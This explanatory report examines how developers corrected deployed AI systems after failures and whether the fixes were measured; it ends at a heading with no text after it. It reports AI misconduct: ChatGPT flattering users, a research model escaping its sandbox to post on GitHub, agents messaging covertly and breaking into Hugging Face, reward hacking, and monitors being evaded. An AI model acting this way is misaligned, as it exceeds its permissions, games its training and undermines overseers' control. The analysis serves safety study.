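# Correcting deployed AI systems after failures: which methods have been shown to work

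## What counts as correcting a deployed AI system, and when is a correction validated?

A deployed AI system is a model that people are using outside testing, together with the instructions, filters and tools its developer has added. Examples are ChatGPT and a coding agent that edits files on a programmer's computer. After release, these systems sometimes make up facts, flatter their users, or take actions nobody asked for. Correcting such a system means deliberately changing it or its successor so that an observed failure goes away. Methods range from switching the system off to training a new model with different data.

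### How a chatbot or agent is built

The core of the system is a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns input into output, and nobody writes them by hand. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

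Post-training teaches a model how to respond to users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to a prompt, reward signals score each one, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's final behaviour.

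The developer then builds a product around the model. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions, goes before what the user types. Filters check inputs and outputs for harmful content. For an agent, the developer also adds tools, such as a web browser, memory or computer access, and the software that lets the model use them over many steps.

Correcting a deployed AI system is harder than repairing ordinary software for two reasons. First, a tendency such as flattering the user is spread across the weights that training produced, so an engineer can't find and delete a line of code for it. Second, the system keeps changing after release, and any fix has to keep working after later updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training.

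### Where a correction can act

The shallowest correction is to remove the faulty version, either by withdrawing the system or by rolling it back to an earlier version. Rollback can work without anyone knowing what caused the failure, as long as the earlier version doesn't have the same fault, but users lose whatever the newer version did better. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

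The next type of correction is to give the system new instructions. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, and the change can reach every user quickly. After an update made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours.

Filters and access limits also leave the model's weights unchanged. A separate program can block certain outputs, and the developer can cap the number of requests, bar some users or remove a tool. But the model still tends to produce the outputs the filter blocks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

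Steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. An engineer finds a direction in these numbers that is associated with a behaviour, then adds or subtracts it every time the model is used.

Weight editing makes a small, calculated and permanent change to a model. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) described the aim as correcting a model's mistake on one input without affecting its behaviour on others. Retraining is a broader change, in which the developer applies more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with new examples or altered reward signals, and the training process finds the new weights. Unlearning, which aims to stop a trained model from showing certain knowledge or abilities, can use either method.

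The most fundamental correction is to remove the cause of the failure before training the next model, for instance by taking harmful material out of the pre-training data or dropping a reward signal that favoured flattery. This is slow, and it is possible only once someone has found the cause.

A rollback can completely remove a failure that a long retraining run might miss, so a deeper correction is not necessarily a better one. Deeper corrections tend to put more of the system's other behaviour at risk, so they need more testing.

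### The deployment-corrections framework

The phrase "deployment corrections" comes from *Deployment corrections*, a September 2023 report by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report covers what a developer should do when checks before release have missed that a model is dangerous, or when a model becomes dangerous after release because users found new ways to extend it. It draws largely on cybersecurity, where organisations prepare for incidents, monitor for them, act, and then recover and review. Its proposals apply only to models that the developer still controls through an online interface.

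Their toolkit has twenty entries in five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often the model may be used, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. Most limit how the model can be used. For example, a developer can block an account, throttle prompts, shorten the amount of text the model can take in at once, or cut power to the data centre. Only two change the model itself. One is removing dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning or related methods, though they warn that reinforcement learning from human feedback only steers a model away from dangerous outputs and does not remove the underlying capability. The other is "narrowing", which means producing fine-tuned versions for specific applications.

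O'Brien and colleagues devote one paragraph to repair, which they call "remediation". They write that a fix may need considerable experimentation and testing to make sure that it has worked and has caused no new problems. They do not say what that testing would involve, and they list the requirements for putting a withdrawn model back into service among their open questions. They illustrate their framework with three invented incidents. The company limits prompts in one, trains better attack detectors in another, and permanently shuts the model down in the third, but it does not change the failing model's weights in any of them.

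This is a fair choice for an emergency plan, where speed comes first. O'Brien (2024), in a later summary of *Deployment corrections*, described the tools as a way to "rapidly restrict access" to a model, and most of them do this. But the summary did not resolve the question of repair. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the same five groups.

More recent surveys suggest that practice has not gone much further. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) examined 9,705 media articles about AI incidents, 6,893 of which contained an explicit response to the problem. The study had to add a category to an existing classification, "Corrective & Restrictive Actions", which covers both repairing a system and restricting it. Counting responses also cannot show how well any of them worked. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review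 covering machine-learning systems in general, found that current responses concentrate on guardrails and automated retraining. It leaves to future work a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause to a suitable action.

### Five tests of a correction

A correction is validated if someone has measured its effect on the failure and on other behaviour, either in the system itself or in one shown to respond similarly. Five tests describe what that measurement should cover, and one hypothetical case illustrates them all.

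Suppose a rail company's chatbot falsely promises refunds to 12 of every 100 passengers who ask about non-refundable tickets. The developer writes 400 sample conversations with correct answers and fine-tunes the model on them.

For a correction to be validated, the failure rate has to fall. The developer asks the new version the same questions as the old one and finds a lower rate of false promises, say 1 in 100, over enough conversations to rule out chance.

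It also has to fall in situations that weren't used to build the fix. The 400 samples were in English and each ended after one question. A held-out test would include passengers who write in Spanish, argue for ten minutes, or ask about a type of ticket missing from the samples. Model-editing researchers include this kind of test in their scoring. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), for example, measures "edit success" by averaging accuracy over the edited input and a neighbourhood of equivalent ones. Without such a test, a result is hard to interpret. In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026), a small module attached to an otherwise frozen model corrected 53.3% of the errors on an exam, but the paper states that every exam prompt appears word for word in the training data. The figure shows that the module can store corrections, but whether it would correct errors on new questions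 is unknown.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. A held-out test that a model can recognize as a test may therefore miss failures that would occur in deployment.

A correction must also leave the system's other behaviour unchanged. A chatbot trained to refuse refunds might start refusing them to passengers who are owed one because the company cancelled their train. Researchers who edit models call this property locality. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* measures it as the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_e}(\cdot|x))$ over unrelated inputs $x$, where $p_{\theta}$ and $p_{\theta_e}$ are the model's predictions before and after the edit and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ. A small value means that the edit changed the predictions on those inputs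 very little.

*A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment* (Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt in medical imaging to combine these requirements. It proposed that a model counts as repaired if it succeeds on unseen cases of the failure type and keeps its earlier correct answers. The researchers tried this on a research model that classifies images of bowel tissue as benign or malignant. They grouped its errors into eight types, fine-tuned it on one type at a time mixed with images it had classified correctly, and tested it on images they had set aside. Accuracy rose from 0 to between 0.88 and 0.99 on the failure types but fell from 1.0 to 0.91 on the previously correct images.

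Accuracy over all images, however, fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The original errors made up only 9% of the images, so even a perfect repair of one type could gain little, while losing 9% of the correct answers lowered accuracy by about eight points. Every repair method Henn and colleagues tried on this dataset made the model less accurate overall. On their other task, finding catheters in ultrasound images, the model started with an accuracy of only 0.59, and the most balanced method raised it to 0.78. When failures are rare, as they usually are in a product that people are willing to use, the criterion therefore needs a strict threshold for the share of earlier correct answers a repair must preserve. Henn and colleagues marked 0.85 as acceptable, which would be far too lax for the rail company. Overall accuracy isn't the only measure that matters, since a rare error may do more harm than many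 common ones. In that case, the developer should say so and weigh that harm against the loss of accuracy.

The effect has to last through later training and use. If the rail company updates its chatbot with new timetables next month, the false promises may come back. Experiments on small research models give reason to check. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that facts edited into GPT-2 XL survived further fine-tuning less well than facts the model had learned in its original training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning all of a model's weights damaged many more edits than training only a small set of added weights. In one setting, however, the share of successful edits rose by 3.37 percentage points after training on unrelated data. Later training can therefore weaken or strengthen a fix, and a developer who tested the fix only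 before that training does not know how well it works now.

Finally, someone should have predicted the size of the effect beforehand. Before training, the rail company's developer writes down that false promises will drop below 2 in 100 and that wrongful refusals will rise by no more than 1 in 100. If wrongful refusals then rise by 6 in 100, the developer learns that nobody understood what the 400 samples would do, which a before-and-after comparison alone would not have shown.

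No list of tests covers everything a chatbot might be asked, so confidence about the untested cases has to rest on some understanding of how a fix works. The best evidence of that understanding is that the fix's maker correctly predicted its effects. Being able to predict effects also determines how many attempts the next correction will take. A single fix that works and does no damage is still good enough, whatever its maker expected.

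Researchers have begun to predict the side effects of a correction before applying it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open-weight models and recorded the effects across 67 behaviours. Side effects were common but largely predictable. Their size depended mostly on which behaviour was targeted, and the researchers could forecast their direction from the model's activations before steering. For fine-tuning, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a procedure in which an AI judge sees only a training dataset and must predict, specifically enough to test, what changes it would cause, even on unrelated prompts. The rail company could run its 400 samples through a similar procedure before training.

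### Three grades of evidence

These tests can be run on a research model, an unreleased checkpoint or a deployed system, and the results are not equally trustworthy.

A research model is one that scientists study outside any product. Experiments on it are inexpensive to run and outsiders can check them, but it is often smaller than the models people use and lacks their system prompts, filters and tools. Good research can narrow this gap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to devise training fixes for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents worked on. The test on larger models is the kind of evidence needed to show that two models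 respond alike, but it does not show that a particular commercial chatbot would respond the same way.

An unreleased checkpoint (a saved version of a model) may be very close to what users will get, but tests on it miss behavior that appears only in real use. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI got mostly good results from its own evaluations and from a trial with a small number of users, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

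Measurements on the deployed system are the most relevant, but they can also be misleading. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update, and it suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial together caused the sycophancy. If complaints about refunds fall after the rail company's update, the cause may be the 400 samples, the new timetables, or passengers no longer asking about refunds. The company could find out by leaving a random half of its passengers on a version that is identical except that it lacks the fix, but those passengers would get false promises for a few more weeks.

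## What did developers do when chatbots misbehaved, and did they measure the result?

Most of the evidence about correcting deployed chatbots comes from OpenAI and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. Both companies have publicly explained what went wrong and how they fixed it. But each company chose what to count and what to publish, and outsiders tested only one of the repairs below, the limits on Grok's image generator.

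### ChatGPT's flattery

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI suspected that the flattery came from a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. Together, the changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, which would have been the direct test.

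Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test of the update, comparing the reactions of users who got the new version with those of everyone else. The test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had much the same weakness as the training. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings would probably do well on such a test whether or not it gave good advice.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considered this the biggest mistake of the episode. The mistake was harder to see at the time, because the testers were mostly worried about tone and style and none of them had flagged flattery. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

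OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm until the rollback, which began on 28 April, but it published no rate of flattery for the faulty, patched or restored version. The missing figures matter less for the rollback, because OpenAI already knew how the earlier version behaved. That version may also have been sycophantic, though, since staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The prompt change is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does.

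OpenAI intended the rollback only as a temporary fix. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the incident, the company promised to change training to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The first figures on retraining came in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI had taken conversations resembling real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

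The live result is the best evidence in any of these cases that retraining reduced a failure in a product people were using. It compares two versions on real conversations over the same period. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the fall came from the new reward. The comparison also used the latest GPT-4o as its baseline, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April.

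*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the more serious objection that training a model against obvious flattery may teach it flattery that users don't notice. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out, since they count only the flattery its scoring recognises. Judges who played no part in the training would help, for instance people shown pairs of conversations in which the user is right in one and wrong in the other. OpenAI did not say who or what judged the live responses.

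The system card also does not show whether the retraining had side effects. gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual responses to be of low severity. The sycophancy training may have had nothing to do with either result. To find out, OpenAI would have had to compare versions of GPT-5 trained with and without the sycophancy reward.

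An update soon afterwards was a small test of whether the repair would last. Users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer, with phrases such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That was the right thing to check, but the announcement gave no numbers. The post's writer complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses where it hadn't before.

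### The goblin habit

The next case was much less serious, but OpenAI investigated its cause more thoroughly. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming, and OpenAI didn't find the cause until after it launched GPT-5.4 several months later, when staff and users noticed many more mentions of the creatures.

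The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI then looked for a cause in training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others on the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

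This still didn't explain why goblins appeared in responses to users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. The company thinks a feedback loop then made the problem worse. Training rewarded playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, and OpenAI reused model-written responses as fine-tuning examples for the next model. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

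This careful investigation makes the reward signal a very likely cause. However, OpenAI did not report an experiment in which it trained two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, to see whether only the first picked up the habit.

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered out training examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed the goblin references. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, which was printed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

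Only the retirement of the Nerdy personality has a published result. A chart of live traffic shows goblin mentions falling in GPT-5.4 Thinking afterwards. Some fall was almost guaranteed, because if Nerdy users' conversations went back to the ordinary rate, about two thirds of all goblin mentions would disappear without any change to the model's weights. The chart therefore shows that OpenAI had found where the mentions were concentrated, but not that it had removed the model's tendency to make them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, and its rate was higher than GPT-5.4's.

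The Codex instruction would be easy to test because OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without it. The company could give both versions the same tasks and count how often each mentions creatures, but it published no such count. It also gave no figures for any model trained on the filtered data, so its account doesn't establish whether later models still have the habit. It didn't report whether the filter had made models worse at answering ordinary questions about pigeons. OpenAI did check how the model was using each word, and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

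Correcting this habit at its source took roughly four months, from the first count of goblin mentions to the retirement of Nerdy, and by then the next model had already learned it. The goblin mentions were harmless, but a dangerous habit could spread through the same loop.

### ChatGPT's responses to people in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. The update covered signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, had outside experts review them, and used them to train and evaluate the model. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and some by rating the model's.

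OpenAI's main claim was that responses falling short of its guides had become 65% to 80% less common, and it published three kinds of evidence for this.

| Area | OpenAI's estimate of the fall in bad responses in live traffic | Clinicians' ratings: fall in bad responses compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: good responses before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% |
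| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% |

The automated tests show the largest change, with the share of bad responses on psychosis and mania falling from 73% to 8%. But AI models did the grading, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so the old version was bound to score low. Even a change with no real benefit might raise the score, because some of the original failures would have happened by chance and would not recur on a second attempt. OpenAI also didn't say whether it had kept the test conversations out of training.

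The clinicians' ratings deserve more trust as judgements of quality, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. The ratings compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compare it with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. Some of the improvement the clinicians saw may therefore have come with the original GPT-5, before OpenAI made this correction. The clinicians also disagreed fairly often. Any two of them reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses, whereas choosing between two verdicts at random would produce 50% agreement.

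The live-traffic estimates are hard to make accurately because the events are extremely rare, though they should be the most useful because they concern real users. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 100 in a million. If a detector caught 99% of these messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, it would find 99 real cases in a million messages and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged messages would be real. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures a great deal, but it did not publish its detector's accuracy. It also reported only relative reductions, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate of bad responses fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

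OpenAI also changed more than the model. In late September, it began testing a system that moves sensitive conversations to a different model partway through (Willison, 2025). It also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI credited its 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to the improved model together with additional safeguards, so other developers can't tell from that figure which of them helped.

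Of these cases, this one has the best-documented side effects. OpenAI compared the August and October versions on other tests, and most scores improved. The score for avoiding extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These are small drawbacks if the main result is right. The addendum did not include a test for excessive caution, such as sending a novelist to a crisis line because a character in her book is suicidal. A model could do this every time and still score perfectly on avoiding unsafe responses.

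OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. If it publishes the results in a consistent form, they will show whether the improvement lasts, but it has cautioned that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

### Grok's instructions and image generator

xAI has mostly corrected Grok's text responses by editing its instructions. In February 2025 users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it, and Igor Babuschkin, one of its senior engineers, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. On 14 May another unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by changing its procedures. According to Engadget's *Grok kept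 talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added a set of obsolete instructions to the ones Grok was using. Staff noticed the offensive posts the next morning and disabled Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. They then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour, and traced it to three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, another to match the tone of the post it was replying to, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these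 instructions, Grok joined in when a thread was full of hate speech.

xAI's account includes the most direct test of a cause among the developers' accounts here. Instructions are much easier to experiment with than training, because an engineer can delete a line and rerun the model within minutes. xAI deleted the obsolete instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the failure. It said this confirmed that the problem was gone, but it published no numbers. Retesting on those posts also can't show how Grok would respond to new ones.

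*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed out that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI's statement did not discuss that change. xAI removed the lines its experiments had identified, but according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the repaired prompt still told Grok to avoid echoing consensus views and to assume that the media were biased.

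Within days xAI had to make another repair. Grok 4, the newest model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about the July incident and called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk thought. Willison (2025) documented that xAI added instructions to rely on independent analysis and to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to one of them, which suggests that the first version hadn't been enough. The surname fault was an unusual kind of recurrence, because xAI had deleted the original cause but Grok could still find news of the failure through its search tool.

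Retraining would be a different kind of repair from changing Grok's instructions. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Musk proposed using Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and training a new model on the result, a plan to change Grok's answers in general. During the July incident, Grok's account said that users' reports helped xAI to update the model and that xAI had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). But in its full explanation, xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model and listed no retraining among the repairs. There are therefore no figures for comparing retraining with changed instructions in Grok.

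In August 2026 Grok posted offensive messages again, this time because users had exploited a loophole involving their X profile biographies, according to IBTimes UK (2026). The method was new, but the weakness looks similar to earlier ones, because text written by X users could still determine what Grok posted.

In a more serious failure, around the end of 2025, people used Grok's image generator on a mass scale to undress women and children in photographs. On 3 January 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the Grok account as saying that xAI had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. The first restriction, introduced within a week, limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, which in theory made abusers easier to identify (Fortune, 2026). Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, replied that people can easily give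 false details and use temporary payment methods. On 14 January, X announced further technical measures.

Nine journalists then tested them for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, they uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. A second round five days later produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so other developers evidently knew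 how to prevent this failure.

The restrictions had some effect, since Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. But Grok still produced them in private conversations, so a developer that counted only public posts could easily have concluded that the repair had worked. Reuters had no results from before the restrictions, so its test measured how much of the problem remained but not how much xAI had removed.

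In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX's AI division, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). The states allege that the January restrictions failed to stop harmful images and turned access to the feature into a source of revenue, and that the companies misled the public about how well their safeguards worked. These are allegations, but they show that claiming a fix works without measuring it can expose a company to a lawsuit.

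### The cases against the five tests

None of these corrections passes all five validation tests. The developers did not publish predictions of how large any of the effects would be, so the table combines that test with what is known about whether the effect lasted.

| Correction | Did the failure become less common? | Did the effect hold in new situations? | Did other behaviour stay the same? | Did it last, and did anyone predict its size? |
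|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback and prompt change, April 2025 | Probably, but no figure | No figure | No figure | No figure; no prediction |
| GPT-5 training against sycophancy, August 2025 | Yes, by 69% to 75% in early live tests against GPT-4o | Yes in live traffic, though subtler flattery may escape the scoring | Mixed results, with no way to isolate this change | OpenAI reported no rise after one later update, without figures; no prediction |
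| Retirement of the Nerdy personality, March 2026 | Yes, according to a chart of live traffic | No: the habit also appeared without Nerdy | No figure | No: GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4; no prediction |
| Goblin instruction in Codex and filtered training data, 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure; no prediction |
| ChatGPT's distress update, October 2025 | Yes, by an estimated 65% to 80% | Partly: live estimates depend on an imperfect detector, and clinicians used an older baseline | Mostly, with slight losses on extremism and factual questions; excessive caution not reported | No later figure; no prediction |
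| Deletion of Grok's obsolete instructions, July 2025 | xAI said so, without figures | Not shown: xAI described a retest on the original triggers | No figure | Related faults appeared within days and again in August 2026; no prediction |
| Limits on Grok's image generator, January 2026 | In public posts, but no rate | No: 45 of 55 and then 29 of 43 test prompts still produced sexualised images | No figure | No long-term figure; no prediction |

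## What did developers do when their agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of these agents ran on unreleased research models or on models whose safeguards the testers had switched off. The evidence therefore comes mainly from unreleased models, with very little from products in ordinary use.

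Both companies put controls around their models, for example by cutting off internet access, adding monitoring or pausing training. They also changed how they train the models, but nearly all the results they published are about the controls.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The earliest of these cases involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work unaided for very long periods and that a limited group inside the company was using. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. On one occasion it was told to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer it was running on, and posted them on the public code site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen and used the method.

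OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, repaired the system and restored access. Most of the repairs were to the system around the model. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions, which it tended to lose track of during long sessions. The company wrote that the retrained model stayed aligned for longer, but it gave no figure.

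OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI had designed the safeguards around failures like the ones it replayed, so this was not a held-out test.

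OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This evidence comes from real use, although only within the company. It supports the repair as a whole, but it can't show whether the retrained model tries to get around restrictions less often, because the monitor was there to stop such attempts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found they could use an internal software-download service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the next stage of the problem didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs.

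The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Engineers rebuilt it, removed exposed passwords and blocked one route to administrator access. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. The repair closed particular security holes but did not discourage the agents from looking for others.

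By 11 July, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. An OpenAI security alert led staff to the activity on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack two days later. It quarantined the research model's weights, stopped the test and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

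OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that training had encouraged the behaviour. Some agents had cheated on training tasks by probing the computers around them and had received high rewards for it. This kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

OpenAI announced most of its other measures in August, in this account and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

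| Measure | What it changes | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access | Surroundings | None in August |
| Monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning; after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Surroundings | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack, according to a retrospective test |
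| Scoring that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Model | None |
| Training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | Model | None |
| Training to keep to the original task and permissions during long jobs | Model | None |
| More examples of safe agent behaviour in pre-training | Future models | None |

The monitoring result may be too favourable, because OpenAI tested monitoring on the same attack after using lessons from it to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

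The largest effect OpenAI measured came from its ordinary product setup, meaning the system prompt and surrounding software that customers' agents have. ExploitGym had been running without this setup. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and in preliminary experiments, adding the product setup cut these attempts by a factor of more than 100. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model still had this tendency when run without the setup.

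No outsider tested the repairs at this stage. According to Fortune (2026), two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

### Did OpenAI's next model behave better?

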